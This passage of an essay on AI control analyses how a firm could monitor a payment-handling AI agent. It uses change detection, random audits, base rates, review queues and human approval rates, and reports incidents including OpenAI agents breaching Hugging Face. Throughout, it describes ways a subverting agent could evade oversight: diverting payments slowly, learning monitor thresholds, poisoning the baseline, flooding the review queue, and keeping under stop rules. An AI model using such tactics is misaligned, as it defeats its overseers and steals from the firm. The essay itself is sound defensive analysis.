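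These assumptions are more plausible for a stove than for a subverting model. If an agent behaves well for 30 runs and then diverts a payment, the monitor has no evidence to distinguish it from an honest agent before the diversion, so it assigns both the same low risk. Prediction seems more useful for the firm's own process. At 3:38, the monitor can calculate that the clerk will soon have too little time to recall a payment, and it can start holding new ones. This calculation requires the current time and the clerk's response time, but no prediction of what the agent will do.

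### Harms without a formal definition

All these methods need a rule precise enough for a program to check, and people can rarely define the harms they fear that precisely. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents. They found that 61% stated no requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals without defining them, such as refusing "anything unsafe".

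They then examined three benchmarks that do state precise requirements and judged that conventional software could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly always with simple checks. That figure is encouraging for the firm, whose agent has a narrow job and a limited set of tools. It probably wouldn't hold for an agent with open-ended tasks, since the few benchmarks with checkable rules were all for agents with specific jobs.

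A precise rule can fail to capture what its author meant. Schneider discusses a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor enforces this only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, some of which may be buried deep in the system. Sankar and colleagues found a similar gap in their tests. Their monitor let through no action that its rules forbade, yet an AI judge that compared the agents' actions with the original plain-English policy found violations in about 6% of the runs. The judge makes mistakes, so the true figure may be higher or lower.

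For rules that require judgment, a firm can use an AI judge as the monitor, but the guarantee is only statistical and may require blocking many harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 such judges on 35 harmful and 97 harmless instructions, setting each judge's threshold to limit the share of harmful instructions it would miss. With a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything, mainly because so few harmful examples were available for setting the threshold. With a limit of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

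No program can check a rule like "pay only for things the firm really received". A payment to an invented supplier with matching paperwork can satisfy every precise rule the firm has written. But a rule can limit a harm without defining it. The firm could set a cap of $10,000 a month on its total payments to suppliers that no employee has visited. The monitor can enforce that cap exactly, as long as the agent can't edit the record of visits. An agent that invents suppliers could then steal at most $10,000 a month through them, even if the monitor never recognizes any of them as fake.

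## How soon there can be evidence of subversion

An agent that steals $10,000 a month through invented suppliers could take it in one payment or in a hundred payments of $100. A hundred payments give the monitor a hundred chances to detect the theft, perhaps before most of the money has gone. If the agent takes everything at once, there may be no evidence until the payment is in the batch.

Nuclear inspectors have to plan for both abrupt and protracted diversion of nuclear material. In its glossary, the IAEA defines diversion as abrupt when a state takes a "significant quantity" in a single action, and as protracted when small amounts add up to that quantity over an accounting period. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The agency's goal for timely detection covers only abrupt diversion, after which a state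 could make bomb parts within the conversion time.

To find a protracted diversion, inspectors compare the material in a plant's records with the material actually there. Measurements are never exact, so some gap is normal, and a state can hide a theft inside it. Suppose the error at one plant has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, and inspectors treat a gap as significant if it exceeds three standard deviations, or 6 kilograms. They then have an 84% chance of noticing that 8 kilograms are missing. At a plant where the standard deviation is 4 kilograms, the same rule raises the threshold to 12 kilograms, and the chance falls to 16%. Even diligent inspectors can't reliably detect the loss at the second plant, because the measurements don't contain enough evidence.

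### Adding up weak evidence

The firm has the same difficulty with small diversions. Suppose 1% of honest payments look odd to the monitor, perhaps because a supplier has changed banks or billed a round sum. A single odd payment is then weak evidence of diversion. If the agent begins to divert about 2% of payments, and all of these look odd, the share of odd payments rises to about 3%. How many payments does the monitor need to check before it can detect the increase?

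Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Veeravalli and Banerjee's *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) plots random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.1 halfway through. The shift is too small to see in the plot, and a good algorithm detects it only after about 500 more numbers.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace the subject back to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. The control charts of that time judged each measurement separately, which works for large faults but can be very slow for small ones. In 1954, Page proposed adding up the evidence in a running sum. The monitor gives each payment a score:

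score = ln(probability of such a payment after the change ÷ its probability before).

An odd payment scores ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01) = 1.10, and an ordinary one scores ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) = −0.02. The monitor keeps a running sum of the scores and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. When the sum reaches a threshold, the monitor raises a signal.

While the agent is honest, the average score is about −0.009, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Once the diversions begin, the average becomes +0.013 and the sum tends to climb. Resetting the sum to zero matters for oversight because months of honest work would otherwise make it very negative, and the agent could divert many payments before it got back to zero.

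### How long the sum takes to climb

Let γ be the average number of payments between false alarms when the agent is honest. Let *I* be the average score of a payment after the change, which measures how much information each payment carries. If the share of odd payments rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, then

*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)],

and the average delay between the change and the signal is approximately

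delay ≈ ln(γ) / *I*.

To keep false alarms as rare as one in γ payments, the monitor must set its threshold at about ln(γ). After the change, each payment brings the sum closer to the threshold by *I* on average, so detection takes about ln(γ)/*I* payments. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no other method can detect the change faster in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favorable moment and after the least favorable payments. In 1986, Moustakides proved that Page's method is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard at any rate of false alarms.

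Suppose the firm accepts one false alarm per 10,000 payments, which is one every 50 hours. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so the formula gives these delays:

| Share of odd payments after the change | Information per payment | Average delay | Time at 200 payments an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 payments | 12 hours |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 700 payments | 3.5 hours |
| 10% | 0.144 | 64 payments | 19 minutes |

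If the firm's only batch of the day settles at 4:00, the clerk can still act on a signal that arrives by 3:41. For the average signal to arrive by then, the agent has to begin by 3:22 at a rate of 10%, or by 12:11 at 3%. An agent that starts after lunch at 3% will usually have its payments settled before the monitor can detect a change.

The firm can't detect subversion much sooner by tolerating more false alarms. If it accepts ten times as many, one per 1,000 payments instead of one per 10,000, the delay at 3% falls from 700 payments to 525, which saves 52 minutes. Each further tenfold increase in false alarms saves the same 175 payments, because the formula contains only the logarithm of γ.

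Better evidence shortens the delay far more. Suppose the monitor also gets the delivery records, so that only 0.1% of honest payments look odd, while all the diverted ones still do. When the agent diverts 2% of payments, the share that look odd rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Each payment then provides more than three times as much information as before, so the delay falls from 700 payments to about 210, which take roughly an hour.

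The delay almost disappears when each observation is very informative. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up. The paper estimates that each token, a word or piece of a word, carries about 3.5 units of information, roughly 270 times as much as a payment in the 3% case. With one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, the formula gives a delay of less than three tokens.

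The delays in the table are rough and probably too long, because the formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that a finer approximation is accurate in the limit of very small changes. That approximation gives about 270 payments at 3% and 40 at 10%, so the firm shouldn't treat 700 payments as the shortest possible delay. But 270 payments still take 80 minutes, and that is an average. The monitor will often take longer, and for soundness the firm needs to know how often.

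### When the agent chooses the change

Bartroff and Tartakovsky state that the basic result assumes independent observations that follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution afterwards. A machine that slips out of adjustment may come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a subverting agent can break all of them.

Not knowing the size of the change is the least serious problem. Lorden showed that, for a wide class of distributions, a monitor can look for changes of many sizes at once and still come close to the same delay when false alarms are rare. Another approach is to take a range of possible distributions and design the running sum for the pair that is hardest to tell apart. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) studies this approach and predicts that it will be slower than a test designed for the correct distributions.

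The agent can lengthen the delay by learning about the monitor before choosing how to change its behavior. Ramtin and colleagues prove that an adversary who knows the tolerated rate of false alarms can make the delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm. At the firm's rate of one false alarm per 10,000 payments, this would suggest a delay of thousands of payments.

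There may also be no change to detect if the agent has diverted payments since its first day, because the firm's baseline for normal payments already includes the diverted ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) mentions that an attacker may similarly teach a system that learns what is normal to treat his activities as normal. The firm would do better to estimate the normal share of odd payments from records that the agent had no part in, such as those of the clerks who did the job before.

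If a diverted payment looks no odder than an honest one, as with the invented supplier whose paperwork matches, *I* is zero and the delay is infinite. No statistical method can help, because the monitor has no evidence to accumulate.

The assumption of independence can fail without any subversion. Odd payments may come in clusters, for example at the end of a quarter, when suppliers send late and corrected bills. A monitor that ignores this will raise more false alarms than the firm planned for. If the firm responds by raising the threshold, the agent can do more subversion during the rest of the quarter before it triggers an alarm. Extensions of the theory cover dependent observations, but to use them the firm would have to know how its payments depend on one another.

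The firm can therefore claim a given delay only for strategies that leave a minimum amount of evidence in each payment. It needs a slower check to catch slower thefts. If the agent needs three months to steal a sum that matters, the firm can ask every supplier for a statement of account at the end of each month and compare the statements with its own records, much as inspectors balance the material in a plant. This check doesn't depend on any single payment looking odd.

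### What a random audit gives

A running sum will rarely catch a single large diversion, because one odd payment adds only 1.10 to the sum and the threshold is about 9. The diversion triggers a signal only if a cluster of honest but odd payments has already brought the sum close to the threshold. Any other protection has to come from examining that payment individually.

The clerk's random audit does this for 10 of the 200 payments in each hour. So far, she has recognized every diverted payment she picked, but suppose she recognizes only 80% of them. The IAEA calls the chance of picking a bad item the selection probability, which is 0.05 here, and the chance of recognizing it the identification probability, which is 0.8. She must both pick a diverted payment and recognize it, so her chance of detecting a single one is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. Even if she makes every call in time for a recall, an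 agent that diverts one payment succeeds 96% of the time.

The same audit is more likely to catch the agent if it keeps diverting payments. She has a 4% chance of catching each diversion, so the first one she catches is, on average, the 25th. But there is a 36% chance that she misses all of the first 25, and the agent would have to divert 74 payments before she had a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it diverts one an hour, 25 diversions take 25 hours of work, and payments in any batches that have settled by then can't be reversed.

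The IAEA uses a simple formula to decide how many items to check. To have a chance of at most β of missing all the bad items among *N*, inspectors check

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)),

rounded up, where *d* is the number of bad items. For one hour's payments, and assuming that the clerk recognizes every diverted payment she picks, this gives:

| Diverted payments among 200 | Calls for a 50% chance of detection | Calls for a 90% chance |
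|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 59 | 137 |
| 5 | 26 | 74 |
| 10 | 14 | 42 |
| 20 | 7 | 22 |

An agent that wants to avoid detection will choose the top row if it can. Inspectors calculate *d*, the number of items a state would have to take from, by dividing the amount the state would need by the amount in each item. The firm can do the same by limiting the size of payments. Suppose the harm is a loss of $100,000. With no limit, the agent needs only one payment, and the clerk has to make 180 calls an hour for a 90% chance of picking it. If the payment system refuses any payment above $10,000, the agent needs ten, and 42 calls an hour give the same chance of picking at least one.

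Spreading the ten payments over ten hours hardly helps the agent. If the clerk checks 42 of the 200 payments every hour, she has a 79% chance of missing each diverted payment, but only about a 9% chance of missing all ten. To limit the theft, the firm has to stop the agent after the first one she finds. The size limit in effect forces the agent to steal gradually instead of all at once, but it also makes suppliers with large bills wait for several payments or for someone to approve an exception.

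All of these figures assume that the clerk chooses payments at random and that the choice is hidden from the agent. The table also assumes that a call about a diverted payment always identifies it. If calls identify only 80% of diverted payments, the chance of catching at least one of the ten falls from about 90% to 84%. At that rate, if only one payment is diverted, even calling about all 200 gives an 80% chance of catching it.

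The calculation of 25 diversions also assumes the chance is 80% every time, whatever the agent has done. If the clerk's misses all involve one kind of forged letter, an agent that always includes such a letter will never be caught.

### Checking a decisive payment before release

The firm can sometimes catch a large theft by noticing the preparations, such as a new supplier or a changed account number. But if the agent can prepare and pay within a few seconds, or if the preparations look like normal work, the payment itself may be the first useful evidence. In that case, the firm can't get useful evidence any earlier by using better statistics.

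A 5% sample is therefore inadequate when a single payment could do all the harm. The firm has to check every such payment and hold it until the check is complete. This may take little work. If four payments an hour exceed $100,000 and each check takes three minutes, a clerk spends 12 minutes of every hour on them. She can still check a random sample of the rest.

The same goes for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a secret to an outsider. The audit has to cover every email that could contain the secret before it is sent.

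A hold gives the clerk time, but it doesn't make her better at recognizing a bad payment. If she still misses 20% of bad payments, one decisive payment in five will get through. So the check should use evidence the agent can't supply. Calling the supplier on a number the firm recorded years ago is better than rereading the agent's explanation.

### When almost every signal is false

An automatic monitor can examine all 200 payments an hour, so it doesn't have the selection problem of an audit. But it will flag some harmless payments, and if bad payments are rare enough, nearly all of its flags will be false alarms.

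Suppose one payment in 100,000 is bad, and the monitor detects 99% of bad payments while raising a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 payments, it will detect the bad one almost every time, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of its signals are real. In general, by Bayes' theorem,

Pr(bad | signal) = Pr(signal | bad) Pr(bad) / [Pr(signal | bad) Pr(bad) + Pr(signal | harmless) Pr(harmless)].

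People tend to forget Pr(bad), the base rate, and assume that a signal from a 99% accurate monitor is 99% likely to be right. Axelsson illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are evidence of an intrusion. If the monitor detects all of these and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces that share to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 0.1%, the share falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. He concludes that the limiting factor for such a monitor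 is its false-alarm rate.

The payment monitor behaves in the same way. If the firm reduced its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the share of signals that are real would rise from 1% to about 50%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change that share.

At 200 payments an hour, 100 false alarms are spread over 500 hours, or one every five hours, so the clerk could easily investigate all of them. Axelsson doubts that this would make the monitor useful, because he expects staff to learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, even when they have time to check every one. The formula can't show whether staff would behave this way. Axelsson found no experiments on computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships.

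*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma. Acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but a firm that ignores signals gets no benefit from the monitor. The paper proposes policies with a waiting time. Waiting seems reasonable against a slow theft, since more evidence will arrive and each payment is a small loss. It works poorly against a single large payment at 3:35, because the clerk has only six minutes to spare and there may be no more evidence to come.

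A second check is often a better use of the time. Suppose the firm follows each signal with another check that is as accurate as the monitor and makes independent errors. If the second check also flags the payment, the probability that the payment is bad rises from 1% to 91%. The firm still detects 98% of bad payments. But the second check adds to the response time, and if it relies on the same forged letter as the first, it adds almost no information.

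The base rate is also the most doubtful number in the calculation. Axelsson assumed his base rate because figures for real intrusions were hard to get. A disease has a fairly stable base rate, but an agent can choose how often to divert payments. If the agent is honest, every signal is a false alarm. If it diverts one payment in 100, 91% of the same monitor's signals are real. The firm doesn't know which case it is in, and a long series of false alarms doesn't rule out that the agent has been waiting for the right payment to divert.

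Soundness doesn't depend on the base rate. If the monitor has a 99% chance of detecting whichever payment the agent would choose to divert, that chance is the same whether such payments are common or rare. The base rate matters for deciding how to respond to a signal. If 99 signals in 100 are false, stopping the agent for a day after each one would be excessive, but holding the payment for a three-minute check would be reasonable. If one payment in 100,000 is bad, a clerk would spend about five hours on checks for each bad payment caught, which is well worth it if the payment is for $100,000.

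## Whether the overseer acts on the signal in time

A three-minute check can save the firm $100,000, but only if the clerk completes it properly before the batch settles. She has to read the signal, believe it and act on it. Any of these steps can fail even when the monitor works perfectly, so the chance of preventing a harm can be much lower than the chance of detecting it.

Suppose the monitor flags 99% of diverted payments early enough. The clerk reads 95% of those signals in time, judges 80% of them correctly, and completes 99% of the recalls she attempts. The firm then prevents 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 74% of diversions. A perfect monitor would raise that to 75%, while a clerk who always judged correctly would raise it to 93%.

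In one experiment, people approved nearly half of the actions that a monitor had correctly referred to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For 44 of the participants, an AI model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to them. The model referred all seven, but the participants approved 46% of them.

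Some participants may simply have wanted the lounge pass, so this doesn't show how people would respond to evidence of theft.

### Warnings before two failures

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, 2012, an internal system at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, began emailing staff about a software error. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. After the market opened, the firm's software sent millions of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

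The first email came at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened. Staff needed about 45 minutes to stop the orders once the losses had begun, so they might well have fixed the problem before the market opened if someone had read the email when it arrived. The cause was an accident, and nobody was trying to hide it.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's own report on a breach by its AI agents. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents during an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do. On-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

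Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack began on July 8 and peaked on July 11–13. The June alert therefore came 11 days before the main attack began. Another alert followed on July 19, and OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible.

Stopping the June evaluation might not have prevented the breach. The decision not to stop it was also harder to make than it looks now, because most alerts of this kind may be harmless. OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But 11 days is much longer than it takes to pause a test, so the staff needed to decide differently, and a faster monitor wouldn't have helped much.

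*Between detection and neutralization*, a Sandia paper by Adams, Green and colleagues, points out that models of security systems often treat the communication between detection and response as inconsequential, although it can determine whether the system works. Knight's 97 emails reached people's inboxes, so a model that counted delivery as communication would have recorded them all as successes.

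### When alarms come faster than people can respond

On July 24, 1994, a lightning strike disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the operators then faced more than one alarm every two or three seconds for several hours. Several of them failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and caused an explosion. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

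Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), concluded in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective. It also criticized control screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. These findings come from one accident, so a designer can't use them to determine the alarm rate at which operators start to miss things, but nobody can investigate every alarm when 25 arrive each minute.

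HSE's guidance, *Why is alarm management an issue?*, requires every alarm to have a defined response, and operators to have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. The firm has to meet this condition even when several signals arrive together. If the clerk needs 19 minutes for each response, she can deal with one signal at 3:30 but not two.

### The review queue

One reviewer can fall behind at a much slower pace than the refinery's. Suppose the monitor holds doubtful payments until a clerk has reviewed them, and a review takes her two minutes on average, so that she can clear 30 an hour. If the monitor holds 12% of the 200 payments, she receives 24 an hour and can keep up. But the payments don't arrive at even intervals, and some take longer to review than others, so a queue still forms. The standard formula for a queue with one reviewer is

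mean time in queue and review = 1 / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of held payments that arrive per hour and μ is the number she can clear per hour. At 12%, this gives 1/(30 − 24) of an hour, or 10 minutes. At 14.5% it gives a full hour.

| Share of payments held | Held per hour | Mean time in queue and review | One payment in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
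| 12% | 24 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 14% | 28 | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 14.5% | 29 | 60 minutes | 3 hours |
| 15% | 30 | Grows without limit | – |

The clerk has only five more payments an hour to review at 14.5% than at 12%, but the average time rises sixfold. Her spare time shrinks from 20% of the hour to about 3%, and she needs that time to catch up after a busy spell.

The formula assumes that payments arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that the clerk takes payments in order without a break. If every review took exactly two minutes, the averages would fall to 6 minutes at 12% and 31 minutes at 14.5%. The formula also describes a queue that has been running long enough for its average delay to stabilize. At 14.5% that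 would take days of continuous work, so a clerk who starts each morning with an empty queue would see shorter delays.

When 14.5% of payments are held, adding a second clerk to the queue cuts the average time from an hour to under three minutes. The firm could also hold fewer payments, but the monitor would then have to let through some that it now flags as doubtful.

A subverting agent can delay the review of a diverted payment by filling the queue first. Suppose the queue is empty at 3:10, and the agent spends the next seven and a half minutes preparing 25 harmless payments that it knows the monitor will hold. It then diverts the 26th. If each review takes two minutes, the clerk finishes reviewing the diverted payment at 4:02. Building guards face this problem too. The US Forest Service's *Fundamental Principles of Security* warns that competent attackers set off nuisance alarms until the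 responders stop responding.

At 4:00, the payment system has to keep holding any payments that no one has reviewed, or the agent succeeds. Holding them means that honest suppliers further back in the queue will be paid late, and managers will be under pressure to make exceptions.

The firm can limit the queue by having the payment system pause the agent whenever ten held payments are waiting or under review. With two-minute reviews, no payment then waits much more than 20 minutes, whatever the agent does. If the monitor holds 12% of an honest agent's payments, then under the formula's assumptions the agent would be paused only about 2% of the time. That seems a small loss of working time for a limit that doesn't depend on the agent behaving randomly.

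### How often people approve without checking

The clerk can also shorten the queue by reviewing less carefully. The best evidence on this comes from AI agents that write and run code, because many of them ask a person for permission before each command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about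 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

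Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. People did much better in Yan's experiment, where participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task. They had only 18 decisions to make, and each request described the proposed action in plain language. They spent about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds a decision. The rate at which people catch bad actions seems to depend heavily on the setting, so a firm can't safely assume that a rate measured elsewhere applies to its own reviewers.

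The wording of an approval request probably matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent had asked, but the request showed only the command, not its effect on the files. Because all the reports describe failures, they can't show how often approval works. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that people examine one large request more carefully than many small ones.

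Some evidence is more encouraging. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a usage study by Anthropic in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Casper and Mindermann report that experienced users let it run this way more often but also interrupt it more often. These users may have stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a whole. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading repeated approval as trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Interrupting an agent also cannot reverse a payment that has already settled.

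The clerk's job differs from the testers' because she telephones the supplier instead of clicking a button. But at 24 held payments an hour, she reaches her fiftieth in a little over two hours. The firm can measure how often she catches bad payments by occasionally putting a fake one in her queue, much as the experiment did. If she misses one in five, the firm has to include that miss rate in ε. The fakes also have to resemble what a capable agent would produce, or her score will overstate how well she catches real ones.

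### Automatic stops and human decisions

The case for an automatic stop is strongest when losses mount quickly. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of unwanted trading, so five minutes of discussion would have cost around $50 million. Senior staff noticed a large volume of trades building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The program that staff used to monitor risk raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. Yet one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

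With an automatic response, a signal can also arrive closer to the deadline and still be useful. If the payment system takes a flagged payment out of the batch within a minute, the signal can arrive as late as 3:59 instead of 3:41. A program also doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment the automatic check blocked the same share of commands regardless of how long the session had lasted.

But a program can respond only to what its rule covers. Knight had an automatic limit on order prices, but it didn't apply to the orders that caused the loss. A clerk who telephones a supplier can learn something no one thought to put in a rule. Stopping an agent can also do damage. Halting it at 3:50 may leave dozens of honest suppliers unpaid, and Davidovic and Tourpe warned that an attacker might trigger the stop deliberately.

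*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often leave users with a poor choice between approving so many requests that they stop paying attention to them and handing the decisions to an AI reviewer over which they may have little or no control.

Holding a harmless payment delays one supplier, while releasing a diverted one may lose the firm $100,000. With the earlier monitor, which raised one false alarm every five hours, the firm could hold every flagged payment automatically and let a person decide whether to release it. A mistaken hold is then easy to reverse, but a mistaken release isn't, and the approval figures suggest that people release things too readily. The firm should therefore require evidence for each release, such as a note of whom the clerk telephoned and what that person confirmed, as well as the clerk's approval.

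Claude Code does something like the reverse. After its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops relying on the check and asks the user to approve each action. By Anthropic's figures, the user is the weaker reviewer, so the decision passes to the weaker reviewer just when there have been the most signals. But a user who sees that the program has blocked the agent three times may be much more alert than the testers were.

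### Deciding in advance when to stop

An overseer can commit to a stopping rule beforehand or judge each case as it arises. The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and thought the firm needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and one attempted repair made the problem worse.

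People deciding whether to stop during an incident usually have a reason to continue. The refinery's operators wanted to keep the unit running, and a team halfway through an evaluation wants its results. If the firm decides in January to stop the agent after any confirmed diversion, nobody has to argue for stopping it in March, when 200 suppliers are waiting to be paid.

A fixed rule is also much easier to include in a claim of soundness, because the firm can calculate what the rule will do against every strategy in *S*. If the protocol leaves the decision to the clerk, the firm has to bound the chance that she decides wrongly, whatever the agent shows her, and her average error rate on ordinary days doesn't provide that bound.

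The best argument for using judgment instead of a fixed rule is that a rule strict enough to stop an agent that steals will often stop an honest one. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of diversions at random and the firm stops the agent after a set number of signals. An agent that keeps trying gets at least one diversion through 10% of the time if the firm stops it at the first signal, 27% at the third, and 88% at the twentieth. But stopping at the first signal would interrupt an honest agent every five hours.

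The firm could instead stop the agent after three signals within an hour. If false alarms come at random, this would interrupt an honest agent only about once in 325 hours. But an agent that knows the rule can limit itself to one attempted diversion an hour. Those attempts alone would never trigger the stop, and on average one would succeed every ten hours. So the firm also needs a rule to stop the agent as soon as the clerk confirms a single diversion. This second rule depends on her judgment only for a question of fact, which she can settle with a telephone call.

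People don't readily commit to firm rules, however. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Their "never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 of the assistant's unrequested actions without anyone having to decide at the time. But of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. The share of unrequested actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action one at a time. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment. But like a daily report, "ask" is not a stopping rule, because it postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be busy or tired.

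One compromise is to let the clerk stop the agent earlier than the rule requires, even on a hunch, but not keep it running once the rule requires a stop. Restarting it requires a second person who wasn't responsible for getting the batch out. The firm still benefits from what the clerk notices, and the rule limits the damage when she notices nothing. This will cause some unnecessary stops, and if there are too many, managers will probably loosen the rule.

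### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

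Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. It will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The article would probably never cover the firm's payment agent, because Annex III lists uses such as hiring and law enforcement, not paying suppliers.

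The article sets no response time. A company could give its staff a stop button, train them to use it, and still send the warnings to a manager who reads them at 5:00. A court might find that such oversight isn't "effective". Regulators could also interpret "safe state" strictly. For the payment agent, a stop that leaves a diverted payment in the batch at 3:59 isn't safe, so the button would have to hold the batch as well as halt the agent. Unlike the article, HSE's alarm guidance explicitly requires that operators have enough time to respond.

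## Whether the signal covers every action and can be trusted

A clerk with a stop button and plenty of time still can't stop a payment if no monitor examined it or if somebody deleted the signal before she saw it. Two of the five premises of soundness rule out these cases by requiring that every harmful course of action pass a monitored point and that the model be unable to alter or silence the signal. Computer security has had a design for this since the early 1970s.

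### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Most defenses at the time kept outsiders away from the machine. A panel advising the Air Force was more worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the panel's report, proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

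1. It runs on every action.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The first two correspond to the premises about coverage and integrity. The third lets an overseer know that the first two hold. Anderson argues that without it there is no basis for certifying that a system is secure.

If some programs are exempt from the first requirement and can skip the check, Anderson treats them as part of the security mechanism, so they have to meet the other two requirements themselves. Suppose the firm pays its rent and other regular bills from a standing list that bypasses the monitor. The list then needs as much protection as the monitor, because anyone who can add a line to it can make an unchecked payment.

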